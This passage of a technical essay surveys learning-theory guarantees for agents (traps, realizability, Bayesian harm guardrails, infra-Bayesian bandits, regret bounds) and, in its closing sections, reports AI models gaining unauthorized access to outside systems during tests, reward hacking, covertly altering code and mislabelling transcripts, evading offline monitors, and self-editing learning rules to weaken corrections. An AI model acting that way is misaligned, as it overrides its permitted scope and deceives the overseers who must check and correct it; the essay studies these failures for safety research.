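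The weak standard is easier to meet, but whether an agent can meet it depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter give a policy that meets it under ordinary geometric discounting in deterministic environments. At step $t$, the policy starts a burst of about $\ln t$ random actions with probability $1/t$. Otherwise, it acts optimally for the first environment, from a fixed list, that fits the history. In the first million steps, this gives about 14 bursts of at most 14 actions each. If the planning horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, however, no deterministic policy meets even the weak standard. An informative burst at step $t$ then takes about $t$ steps, so exploring worsens performance on a fixed share of the steps being averaged.

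An agent can get around the first of these theorems by exploring at random. If it explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it explores infinitely often, even though it is very unlikely to explore at any given late step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this idea in an agent called Inq. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and follows each with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring goes to zero.

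| Agent | What it achieves in all computable environments | Condition on the planning horizon |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Neither standard | |
| Thompson sampling | The *expected* gap goes to zero | None |
| BayesExp | Weak asymptotic optimality | It grows more slowly than time |
| Inq | Strong asymptotic optimality | It stays bounded |

Thompson sampling fails to meet the strong standard because it commits to each environment it draws. In an example from Leike et al., the agent keeps returning to a dead end that might have opened since its last visit. These trips become rarer but never stop, and the agent always finishes them, even though turning back halfway would be better.

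BayesExp explores only when it expects to learn more than a threshold amount, and it meets the weak standard because that threshold falls over time. Lattimore and Hutter (2014), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration*, show that carefully combining a Bayes-optimal policy with an exploring one also gives sample-complexity bounds, which limit how many steps the agent spends acting badly. Such bounds can also fail to account for traps. Lattimore and Hutter note in their earlier paper that under guarantees of this kind for arbitrary finite Markov decision processes, an agent in hell also counts as optimal.

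### Destroyed or incapacitated

An asymptotically optimal agent has to enter traps, because any of them might contain a reward it can't discover any other way. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues put it informally in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality*: "either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

The 2020 theorem by Cohen and colleagues makes this precise. It assumes that the true environment is computable and that the agent's value there does not approach the maximum of 1, though the agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call an event $E$, such as the agent's destruction, accessible infinitely often if a recognizable type of situation keeps coming up in which some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps, would cause $E$ with probability at least some fixed $\varepsilon$. Under these assumptions,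 if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 either $E$ happens or it stops being accessible in this sense.

The proof rests on the "Try Everything" lemma, which says that in any recognizable situation that keeps coming up, an asymptotically optimal agent will try every computable course of action infinitely often. Suppose a robot regularly passes a staircase and rolls towards the edge exactly seven times in its life. There is a computable environment that matches the true one until the eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. The robot's whole history fits that environment. If it were the true one, the robot would keep passing the stairs, one attempt away from that reward, and never make the attempt. Its value would stay well below the optimum, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any other finite number of attempts.

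If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000. Over infinitely many attempts, it is certain to be destroyed unless it is incapacitated, which here means losing access to the stairs and everything else that could destroy it.

For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker. Either $E$ happens, or the opportunities to cause it stop making up a positive share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if a heaven is available, so they would still be in danger without the no-heaven assumption.

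The theorem gives no time limit, which can make it less alarming but is not much of a defence of asymptotic optimality as a standard. If the robot approached the stairs with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, it would make only about 14 attempts on average in its first million steps, and would expect to reach 1,000 attempts only after about $e^{1000}$ steps, which is longer than any machine will run. But the guarantee of asymptotic optimality has no deadline either, and an agent that puts off the dangerous experiments delays what it would learn from them.

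Restricting the class of environments is a better way to avoid this result. The proof requires the class to include worlds in which heaven begins after the eighth attempt, the ninth, and so on. An asymptotically optimal agent must succeed in each of these worlds, however improbable. For example, a child might wonder whether jumping from high enough would let him fly, but think it unlikely and never try. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try it.

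### What each standard is good for

Ordinary regret is the right measure when actions don't affect later rewards, as in forecasting or choosing which advertisement to show. It also requires almost no assumptions about the environment.

Asymptotic optimality is suited instead to testing whether an agent has learned its environment. No learner can guarantee sublinear regret in the Heaven or Hell problem, so that standard can't be used to rank agents there. Pareto optimality can't be used either, because every agent satisfies it. Asymptotic optimality measures each agent's performance from its current position, so it distinguishes agents that keep learning from those that stop too soon. It is also a fair standard for a controller that takes over an already damaged machine.

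In recoverable environments, the choice between the standards matters less. Leike and his co-authors prove that, under mild conditions on the discounting, if the expected gap goes to zero in such an environment, regret measured from the start is sublinear. Without recoverability, even the optimal policy for discounted reward can have linear regret. Suppose one option earns 1 per step for 100 steps and then nothing, while another earns 0.5 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first has a value of 0.63 and the second 0.5, so the optimal policy takes the first. After a million steps, it has earned 499,900 less than the second option would have.

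The comparison from the start is the one that matters to people who have to live with the results. A hospital wants to know what it lost by using this surgical robot instead of the previous one, and it is little comfort that the robot performed well after a fatal error. In such settings I think asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal, because an agent can achieve it in every computable environment only by being reckless. The alternative, as with AIXI, is to judge the agent by its expected value before it starts. An agent judged this way can leave a dangerous possibility untested, but only if its prior makes the danger likely enough.

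A prior can also greatly reduce the reward an agent loses while learning. Leike et al. describe bandits in which one arm is known to give a reward slightly below 1, exactly one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With 100 unknown arms and a known arm that gives 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with the known arm and loses 0.1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling loses about 50 while it looks for the best arm.

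Cohen and colleagues respond to their own theorem with an agent called Mentee, which explores only by handing control to a mentor. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would, and the probability that it hands over control goes to zero. In their simulation of a simple environment with traps, it outperformed both its weak mentor and the asymptotically optimal agents.

An agent with a mentor can still be judged by either comparison. Plaut and colleagues object that nearly all earlier reward guarantees for such agents judge the agent from wherever its past errors have left it. If the agent drives into a ditch, it is compared with what the mentor could do from the ditch, so the guarantee depends on the mentor's caution to keep the agent on the road. Their own measure, mentor-relative regret, counts all the reward lost by driving into the ditch.

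## Whether the true environment must be among the learner's hypotheses

Kosoy's delegation theorem, the performance bound for the Golden Handcuffs agent and most results on asymptotic optimality assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one the learner considers possible. A mathematician can satisfy this assumption by making the class of environments very large, but a real machine cannot use such a class, so it matters what happens to a guarantee when the true environment is not in the learner's class.

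### The weight of the truth

The logarithmic bounds for Bayesian prediction are useful only if the true environment $\mu$ has a positive prior weight $w(\mu)$. Over the whole future, the predictor's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of someone who knows $\mu$ by at most $\ln(1/w(\mu))$. This bound is 13.8 units for a prior weight of one in a million and 27.6 for one in a trillion. If the weight is zero, the bound is infinite and so provides no guarantee.

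A learner that only predicts can cope when the true environment is not among its hypotheses, because it still predicts nearly as well as the best of them. An agent that also chooses actions is at greater risk, because the hypothesis that best predicts what it usually sees may be badly wrong about an action it has never tried.

### Agents smaller than their world

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that realizability is implausible outside closed tasks. The world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complex, so no class of hypotheses the agent can compute with will contain a complete description of the world. For example, a warehouse robot can't hold an exact model of a warehouse in which ten other robots have computers as large as its own.

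Even an agent with unlimited memory may not have the true environment among its hypotheses. AIXI's hypotheses include every computable environment, but AIXI itself is not computable, so they don't include a world containing a second AIXI. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes such difficulties to self-reference, which makes it in a certain sense impossible for an agent's model to reflect a world that includes the agent.

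Game theorists call one form of this the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that Bayesian players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives the others' actual strategies some positive probability. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best strategies for players who assume their opponents' strategies belong to it. For two decades the literature consisted mostly of small examples and impossibility results.

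No ordinary program can correctly predict a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite. Reflective oracles, introduced in 2015, remove this obstacle by randomizing. Such an oracle answers questions like "does this program output 1 with probability above 1/2?", even about programs that consult the oracle. When the probability is exactly 1/2, it may answer by tossing a coin. The program that does the opposite of its prediction then outputs 1 half of the time, so neither answer is wrong.

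*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used these oracles to build a class of environments that can contain Bayesian agents who reason about that same class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this work did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They construct a class that contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal strategies for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with such priors converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone. Players who don't know the game still converge if they use Thompson sampling. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that consistent beliefs also exist for agents that are part of the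 universe they predict.

These results solve the problem of self-reference by showing that two ideal agents can each have the other among their hypotheses. They leave the problem of size unsolved for a robot with a fixed memory, because the agents' strategies are only limit-computable. A program can approximate such a strategy ever more closely, but it cannot tell how close it is.

### A safety guarantee that needs the truth

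Realizability matters most when the guarantee is about harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action if its risk is too high. The paper compares the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, one of which is correct. A majority vote can miss a danger if the correct member is in the minority, but the most pessimistic member's risk estimate is never below the correct member's.

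The guardrail therefore uses the highest risk under any theory that is still plausible. A theory counts as plausible if its current probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $P(i^*)$ be the prior weight of the true theory. If $\alpha<\delta P(i^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every action,

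$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\ \le\ \max_{i\ \text{plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

The proof starts from the fact that, when the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its current probability does not rise on average. So the chance that this inverse ever grows by a factor of $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. If it never grows that much, the probability of the true theory stays above $\alpha$, and since the probabilities of all the theories sum to 1, the true one always counts as plausible.

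The prior weight appears here directly instead of in a logarithm, so $\alpha$ has to shrink in proportion to it. With $P(i^*)=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ has to be below 0.0005. If the leading theory has a probability of 0.1, up to about 4,600 theories can then be plausible. With a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, the limit rises to about 48 million. Nobody knows the weight of the true theory, so a designer can't be sure that a chosen $\alpha$ is small enough.

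Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a ten-armed bandit that explodes when a reward is too high. The agent gave equal prior weight to 1,024 possible reward vectors, including the true one, so a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. With $\alpha$ close to 0, the guardrail kept explosions low but rejected almost every action, so rewards were also low even though the agent's hypotheses included the truth. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. At values in between, it performed about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the risk over all theories.

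If the learner's hypotheses do not include the truth, the theorem no longer applies. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues note that belief then concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, roughly those that predict the data best. Such a theory can be wrong about harm. Suppose a gauge reads high half the time, and opening a valve causes an explosion. Under theory A, the gauge reads high 60% of the time and the valve is safe. Under theory B, the gauge reads high 30% of the time and the valve is deadly. Both are wrong about the gauge, but A is closer. After 200 readings, the evidence typically favours A by about 600,000 to 1. With $\alpha=0.0005$, the guardrail then ignores B and lets the agent open the valve.

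Sometimes a false theory fits the data as well as the true one. For example, one theory might be that a sensor reports harm when harm occurs, and another that "harm" is whatever the sensor records. Both fit equally well until someone tampers with the sensor. A small enough $\alpha$ keeps both theories under consideration, so the guardrail can block the first act of tampering if tampering is harm under the true theory.

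### Learning whenever learning is possible

One way to assume less is to drop the hypotheses altogether. In *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, Hanneke (2017) observes that anyone who sets out to learn already assumes that learning is possible, and asks whether a single learner could succeed on that assumption alone. He calls such a learner optimistically universal. It would fail only where no other learner could be relied on to succeed.

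In his setting, a random process produces inputs $X_1,X_2,\dots$, and an unknown function gives the right answer for each. A learner succeeds under a process if its average loss goes to zero whatever the function is (apart from functions too irregular to measure). The only restriction is on the inputs. When the learner sees the right answer after each guess, the condition is as follows. Divide the possible inputs into countably many cells $A_1,A_2,\dots$ in any way at all. Then, with probability 1,

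$$\frac{\text{number of different cells visited by } X_1,\dots,X_T}{T}\ \to\ 0$$

The inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on violate this condition because every input is new and earlier answers give no information about the next one. The inputs 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on satisfy it. The first million contain only 1,414 different numbers, so a learner that memorizes answers is wrong on at most 0.14% of them.

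Hanneke proved that the condition is necessary. He offered $5,000 for determining whether one learner succeeds whenever learning is possible, and $1,000 for determining whether the condition is also sufficient. In *Universal Online Learning*, Blanchard (2022) proved that both are true when losses are bounded. His learner gives each new input the answer of the most similar input in its memory, and deletes a remembered input after using it twice. Without this limit, a misleading example can cause errors indefinitely.

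A learner that stops learning after its training data needs a stronger condition. For any sequence of sets of inputs that shrinks to nothing, the expected long-run share of inputs that fall in those sets must shrink to zero. The sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, and so on fails this condition, because the sets "$k$ or more" shrink to nothing but every input eventually falls in each of them. Hanneke also proved that, for typical infinite input spaces, no learner that stops after training succeeds under every process that meets the condition, but a learner that keeps adjusting to new unlabelled inputs can succeed under all of them.

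*A Theory of Optimistically Universal Online Learnability for General Concept Classes* (Hanneke and Wang, 2025) returns to hypothesis classes and determines, for yes-or-no answers, which classes of functions have an optimistically universal learner. Without realizability, the learner only has to match the best function in the class, but the required conditions on the inputs are the same as when the class contains the true function. *Universal Multiclass Transductive Online Learning* (2026) describes the case in which every input process allows learning, which requires that the class have no infinite Littlestone tree. Such a tree would let an adversary force a mistake in every round forever.

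The optimism has limits that matter for safety. Hanneke proved that if there are infinitely many possible inputs, no statistical test can reliably determine from data whether a process allows learning. If the loss from a single error can be arbitrarily large, learning is possible only when the process produces finitely many different inputs.

The positive answer also fails for learners that act. Blanchard, Hanneke and Jaillet (2023), in *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits*, consider an online store that sees a customer, recommends a product and learns only whether that recommendation worked. One learner succeeds whenever any learner could if the process generating rewards never changes (at least with finitely many products), but no such learner exists in general if that process can change over time.

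In the proof, a store can offer each customer a safe product or an uncertain one. While new customers keep arriving, trying the uncertain product costs too much, so a successful learner must try it less and less. Then the same customers return many times with the same tastes. The learner should now find out what each of them likes, but it has almost stopped experimenting. Some learner can handle each situation, but no single learner can handle both.

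Even this model leaves out traps, because the store's recommendations do not determine who visits next. In the Heaven or Hell problem, each of the two worlds has a policy that succeeds in it, but no single policy succeeds in both. So the assumption that success is possible is far too weak for an agent whose mistakes are permanent.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, keeps the hypotheses but lets each be incomplete. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. For example, a robot might assume that a lift is never out of order for more than an hour and assume nothing about the people who use it. Its hypothesis is then the set of all distributions that fit this assumption. The true distribution only has to be in the set, which is much easier for a small agent to achieve.

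The agent assigns no probabilities within the set, a kind of ignorance known as Knightian uncertainty. It values a policy by the worst case:

$$\underline V(\pi)=\inf_{\mu\in\Psi}\ \mathbb E_\mu^\pi[\text{reward}]$$

If the true environment is in the set $\Psi$, the agent can expect at least this much. When an observation rules out some possible futures, the agent records the value those futures would have had, which keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan.

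Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, applies the idea to learning. Each arm $x$ has an unknown set $K(x)$ of distributions, and an adversary picks one of them every time the agent pulls that arm. Regret over $N$ rounds is relative to what the best arm is sure to earn on average:

$$N\cdot\max_x\min_{p\in K(x)}\mathbb E_p[r]\ -\ \mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^N r_t\Big]$$

Kosoy gives an algorithm with an upper bound on this regret for classes loosely analogous to linear bandits, in which an arm's expected reward is a linear function of its features. The thesis also proves lower bounds for special cases. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) treats hypotheses of this kind more generally. Its central quantity is the largest regret the agent could still suffer, when choosing its actions as well as possible, under hypotheses that look almost the same as its current estimate.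 When this quantity is small, any hypothesis that would cause a large regret also produces observations that distinguish it from the estimate.

An example from Aryal and colleagues shows that the benchmark is modest. In each round, the first arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 can be from 0.3 to 0.7, and the second arm's from 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. It does so even if the first arm has given more reward in every round so far, since an adversary might be luring it to that arm.

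That caution seems excessive here. Because the second arm never averages less than 0.4, a no-regret bandit algorithm also averages at least 0.4 in the long run, and it would exploit the first arm as well. The worst-case approach is easier to justify when actions affect later rewards, since ordinary regret can then fail to count most of the loss.

Incomplete hypotheses can also describe environments that respond to the agent's policy and not just to its actions. In a small version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $10 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1. Aryal and colleagues report that their agent makes the optimal choice, taking only the closed box, when the predictor's accuracy is above 55%. The agent knew the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, so this tests its decision rule and not its ability to learn.

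### The trap-bandit experiment

Aryal and colleagues also built a bandit problem in which an infra-Bayesian agent can learn. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm also has a small chance of giving a reward of −1,000.

The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent has the same beliefs about the two arms but assigns no probability to risk, and judges each arm by the worse of the two kinds of world. Regret is relative to the best policy for the true world. These are the results for agents that always choose the action they currently rate highest:

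| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent matches a Bayesian with the right prior and does far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Thompson sampling hardly helps the misinformed Bayesian, which still has a median regret of 595.2. In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent has about 100 times the median regret of the Bayesian. It avoids the better arm, so it loses the 0.4 difference between the arms in almost every round and never finds out that the better arm is harmless.

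The Bayesian agent fails like this only if its prior is very wrong. The regret figures are consistent with a 1% chance of catastrophe per pull, which reduces reward by 10 units on average. A Bayesian that knows which arm is otherwise better would therefore avoid that arm once the probability of a risky world exceeded 4%. A designer who was unsure about the risk and gave it a probability of 10% or 50% would get a cautious agent without any new theory. The experiment supports using infra-Bayesianism to protect against a confident mistake in the prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret is still linear and that the agent works only for small problems without states.

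### What good performance implies about the agent

Bayesian theorems show that an agent will perform well if the true environment is among its hypotheses. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a kind of converse, that an agent that performs well on enough goals must have learned how its environment works.

The environment is a finite, fully observed Markov process in which every state is reachable from every other. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ steps to achieve, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with

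$$|\hat P-P|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose pressing a button calls a lift within a minute 70% of the time. The agent's first action commits it to one of two outcomes, that the lift will come at most $k$ times in 100 presses or that it will come more than $k$ times. Its goal is then to press the button 100 times and get the outcome it chose. A competent agent chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and "at most $k$" when $k$ is large. The value of $k$ at which it switches shows roughly how often it expects the lift to come. With $\delta=0.1$, the error in this estimate is at most about 0.07 for $n=101$ and 0.007 for $n=10{,}001$.

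Long goals are essential, because Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal about the next step while its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although the trained agents violated the theorem's assumption by failing completely at some goals, the average error was low, and it shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length $n$.

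Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a version that needs only a low *average* regret $\bar\delta$ over the test goals and allows the agent to randomize. For any $\gamma$ between 0 and 1/2, the average error is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}}+\bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma}$$

plus a term of order $1/n$. With $\gamma=1/4$, $n=10{,}000$ and an average regret of 1%, this is about 0.03. Unlike in the earlier theorem, longer goals can't remove the whole error, because the second term doesn't depend on $n$.

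Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of the environment's state. If the tests often include pairs of histories that call for opposite confident bets, an agent with low average regret must remember enough to tell the two histories in such a pair apart. Bets at even odds don't reveal how confident the agent should be, because an event with a probability of 0.6 and one with a probability of 0.9 call for the same choice. The event's probability can be estimated by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced, and an agent with no regret, the typical error is at most 0.05.

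Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with such guarantees are effectively confined to "solvable" domains, where it is feasible to learn the dynamics and plan with them. In other domains, an agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks it has not practised, and it will have to learn while doing them, only as fast as the environment responds to its actions.

This conclusion applies to agents that must achieve many long-term goals. It does not affect guarantees relative to rival methods, because those guarantees need no model of the world. It also does not require even a general agent's model to be exact, which is a weakness where safety is concerned. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the bound for $n=101$ and $\delta=0.1$ allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the performance standard for every goal of that length without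 learning that one of its routine actions causes a disaster once in a thousand uses.

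## Whether the assumptions can be checked for present AI systems

The most capable AI agents of 2026 are language models. A company trains a neural network to predict text, trains it further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Such an agent doesn't run exponential weighting, UCRL2 or the Golden Handcuffs rule, so the theorems about those methods don't cover it. A designer could still combine one of these rules with a language model, for example by using the model to propose actions and a mentor-based rule to determine when to ask for help.

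The guarantee would depend on four assumptions: the class of environments includes the one the agent will face, the reward measures what people want, the mentor or fallback policy is safe, and the learning rule remains the one described in the proof.

### The environment and the reward

Nobody writes down the class of environments for a trained agent. Its developers run tests and assume that deployment will resemble them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a case in which a much simpler assumption was false. In some cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. In four incidents, the models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

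In a sealed simulation, every policy is guaranteed not to harm outside systems, even a policy that attacks everything it can reach. This guarantee disappears entirely once the seal is broken, whereas many of the bounds in earlier sections only get looser as the environment gets harder, for instance when its diameter grows.

A tester can easily check for an internet connection by trying to reach an outside address before each run, but this checks only one feature of one environment. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in deployment is an open research problem. Its own testing before release had not revealed misconduct this severe, and had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted scope.

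The assumption about reward is harder to test, because a regret bound holds for whatever reward the agent receives. More reward data can't show that the reward is the wrong one, so testers need a second measure and tasks where the two disagree. After the incidents, Anthropic built an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in roughly 30%. Anthropic says uncertainty about the setup makes it hard to know how concerning these rates are. It also reports that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its designers did not intend, becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

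The second measure can also stop being independent. If a developer trains on it, it becomes part of the reward, and the developer needs a third measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has taught the models to game those benchmarks.

### The mentor and the fallback

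An agent that imitates a mentor inherits the mentor's risk, so somebody has to know how large that risk is. The obvious test is to count. If a mentor makes $n$ independent decisions of the same kind without a catastrophe, an observer can be 95% confident that the risk per decision is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Three million clean decisions therefore support a risk of at most one in a million. At exactly that risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a million decisions is 63%. To keep the chance below 1%, the risk per decision has to be about one in a hundred million, which takes 300 million clean decisions to confirm. No surgeon or pilot has such a record, and people trust them for other reasons, such as an understanding of how accidents in their field happen.

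The count also requires that someone notice every failure. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

A machine could act as mentor often enough to build up a long record. It would probably have to, because a mentor may need to answer on half of the first million steps in a ten-dimensional problem, or stay in control for most of them under the Golden Handcuffs schedule. But the evidence on language models in this role is mixed. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues report simulations in which frontier models, acting as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. Even a competent model is an unsafe mentor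 if it grades other agents dishonestly.

An honest machine mentor can fail too. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably caught such behaviour. But a set of offline monitors that read the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor acting alone, but a mentor that reads the agent's account of the situation before deciding may behave worse than it did while someone was checking its record.

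### A learning rule that the agent can change

A regret bound applies to a particular learning rule. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, argue that such bounds stop applying to an agent that can edit its own rule. The agent might reduce its sensitivity to feedback, change how it assigns credit so that corrections count for less, or drop the hypotheses that a correction would have favoured. If corrections tend to lower its expected reward, an edit that weakens them looks like an improvement, even if the agent has no wish to resist people.

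A forecaster that uses exponential weighting can lose its guarantee by editing its own rule. In the earlier example of two methods with scores of 55 and 50 after 100 rounds, the leader has 76% of the weight. Suppose the forecaster now edits its rule so that later scores no longer count. If the leader is wrong in each of the next 10,000 rounds and its rival is right, the forecaster loses 0.76 per round, or about 7,600 in total. Under the original rule, Schurz's bound would have limited its regret over the whole run to about 148. The bound doesn't apply to the edited rule, even though the program still produces a weighted average in every round.

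One could object that an agent that edits its rule is just a larger fixed rule, and Wang and colleagues accept that this describes some self-edits. If the possible edits are known in advance and not too numerous, a guarantee can cover them all. For example, the bound for empirical risk minimization was 0.019 with 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples. An agent that can switch between 1,000 classes of that size has at most a million candidates, and the bound rises only to 0.026. Wang and colleagues cite the general condition from their earlier work, that guarantees for every data distribution survive only if the capacity of everything the agent can reach by editing stays bounded. The claim that regret bounds no longer apply therefore seems right for unrestricted editing but too strong when the agent chooses from a fixed set of edits.

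Their experiment adds little to the argument. They trained two learners on the same artificial classification task, stopping one at a fixed budget and letting the other run for 2.4 times as long. The learners reached 91.7% and 91.5% accuracy. The same corrective training then improved the first learner's result by 0.0050 and the second's by 0.0044. The difference between these gains is 0.0006, well below the reported spreads of 0.0039 and 0.0033. In addition, neither learner edited its own rule.

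The tests that Wang and colleagues propose are more useful. An auditor could apply a fixed batch of corrections after each self-edit and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes on cases outside the batch. The agent could keep an edit only if it preserved both performance and this capacity for correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the check is worthless if the agent can edit it, so something outside the agent's control has to enforce it.

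The weights of many deployed language models stay fixed while people use them, but this may not satisfy the premise, because the models also help to build their successors. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July 2026 models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If models contribute to the methods that train the next version, a guarantee for one version doesn't apply to the next unless someone proves it again.

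### Machine-checked guarantees for reflective agents

Some agents learn without changing their weights. After a failure, they write themselves instructions and reuse them on later tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove regret bounds for these agents in *Counterfactual Regret for Reflective Agents with Lean-Verified Guarantees*. All thirteen numbered results have proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

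The regret here is policy regret over $T$ tasks, relative to the best procedure in a fixed class. With slightly simplified notation, the main bound is

$$R_T\ \le\ U_T+A_T+T\big(\delta_T+(1-\rho)^{k}\big)+\kappa B_T$$

Each term isolates an assumption:

- $U_T$ mainly covers the loss from having to find out which stored instruction works best.
- $A_T$ counts the tasks that pass while the agent is still producing a new instruction.
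- $\delta_T$ is the shortfall in quality of a successful instruction.
- $\rho$ is the minimum chance that an attempt produces a suitable instruction, which the agent then validates and keeps, and $k$ is the number of attempts.
- $\kappa B_T$ limits the effect of differences between the software that actually runs and the reference algorithm in the proof.

If $\rho=0.1$ and the agent makes 50 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.5%, which adds about 52 to the regret over 10,000 tasks. But $\rho$ is a minimum that has to hold after *every* possible history of failures. If there is a kind of task for which the model never writes a useful instruction, $\rho$ is zero and the bound exceeds $T$, so it guarantees nothing. A tester can estimate $\rho$ from a sample of histories but can't establish a minimum over all of them that way.

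The last term is just as hard to check. Without a limit on how much one deviation can affect later tasks, a difference of $\varepsilon$ per step between the real software and the reference can change the total loss by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. Over 10,000 steps, a difference of one in a million changes the total by at most 100, which is tolerable, but a difference of one in ten thousand can change it by up to 10,000, which makes the bound useless.

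Li and colleagues also construct an agent that satisfies all the conditions. With 100 attempts it faces 10,100 tasks, and its regret is at most 270, whereas an agent that never reflects has a regret of 10,100. Because the comparison class includes only immediate repair and no reflection, and the agent works from verified templates, this example shows that the conditions are compatible, but not that any commercial agent meets them. Li and colleagues leave that to be shown for each application, writing that "Applications must establish their contracts."

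I find this more valuable than the regret bound. Lean rules out errors in the reasoning, leaving a list of conditions that critics can challenge one at a time.

### What generalization bounds say about language models

There are also theorems about actual language models and not just about idealized agents. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, bound how badly a trained model can do on new text. Their method extends the bound for finite classes of hypotheses by giving shorter descriptions more weight. In its simplest form, if a program of $K$ bits describes the model and the training set has $m$ independent documents, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

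$$\text{error on new text}\ \le\ \text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

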